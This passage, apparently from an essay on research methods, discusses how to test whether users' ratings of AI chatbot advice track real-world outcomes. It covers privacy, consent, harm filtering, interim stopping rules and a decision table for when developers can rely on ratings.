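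Collecting more data makes dropout less of a problem, but intrudes further on people's lives. BITE, the browser extension that collects second ratings, offers a reasonable compromise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues explain that it keeps the user's browsing history on their own computer and, when collecting the second rating, requests permission to share the history since the conversation. Researchers studying job advice could also ask for permission in stages, and keep names separate from answers. They should never contact an employer without the participant's agreement, and should also get consent from any friend who reports on a participant.

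### Consent and harm

Companies can randomise their users without telling them, but they shouldn't do this to people deciding whether to resign. Participants need to know that a computer will pick their advice at random, that it may not be the advice they preferred, and that they can ignore it or leave the study. Walter, Blaha and Esserman describe the Zelen design for medical trials, in which researchers randomise patients before asking for consent. In one version, patients who get standard care may not know they are in a trial, which has raised ethical concerns.

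The researchers must also be unsure which answer is better. If A wrongly tells the woman that she can claim unemployment benefit straight after resigning, nobody should get A. In the UK government's trial, a program checked every message from the chatbot and replaced those it flagged as harmful before participants saw them. Luettgau and colleagues later reviewed the flagged messages by hand, and estimate that without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

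A filter like this is clearly right, but ratings might be least reliable for the answers it removes, so a good result from the study would apply only to answers that had passed the filter.

Safeguards won't prevent all harm, so an independent committee should check the results at set times and stop the study if one group is suffering clearly more serious harm, such as homelessness or self-harm. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, would raise it to about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. The committee can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop early because the results look good.

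Harm may appear only after every participant has received advice. In that case, stopping the study has to include telling participants what the researchers have found and offering them a human adviser. Anyone who reports an emergency should get help at once, whatever advice they received, and the researchers should still count the emergency as an outcome.

### A rule for using ratings

Before seeing any results, a developer should set a margin, the smallest average benefit that would make ratings worth relying on. With a margin of one point on a 100-point scale, the rule could be:

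| Result of the study | Use of ratings |
|---|---|
| The estimate is at least one point, its whole uncertainty range is above zero, and the system with more wins also left people better off | Alone |
| The results fit neither of the other rows, or cover only early outcomes | With follow-ups |
| The whole uncertainty range is below one point, the system with more wins clearly left people worse off, or people given their preferred answer suffered clearly more serious harm | Not relied on |

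If more than one row fits, the developer should follow the most cautious one. With an estimate of 1.5 points and a range from 0.5 to 2.5, the developer could use ratings alone, provided they also ranked the systems correctly. If the range were −1 to 4 instead, the developer would need follow-ups.

Developers can use ratings to eliminate versions that almost everyone dislikes, then use follow-ups to compare how people fare with the rest. When the outcome takes a year to appear, a company can release the new version and keep a random group of consenting users on the old one. Where ratings can't be relied on, they may still help with layout and tone, but developers should not use them to decide what the system advises.

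If a study supports using ratings alone, that permission should cover only the kinds of question and system it tested, and should end if the developer starts training on the ratings in a new way. Most requests for limericks need no study. But when the main consequences come months later, developers should use ratings only alongside follow-ups until a study supports using them alone.
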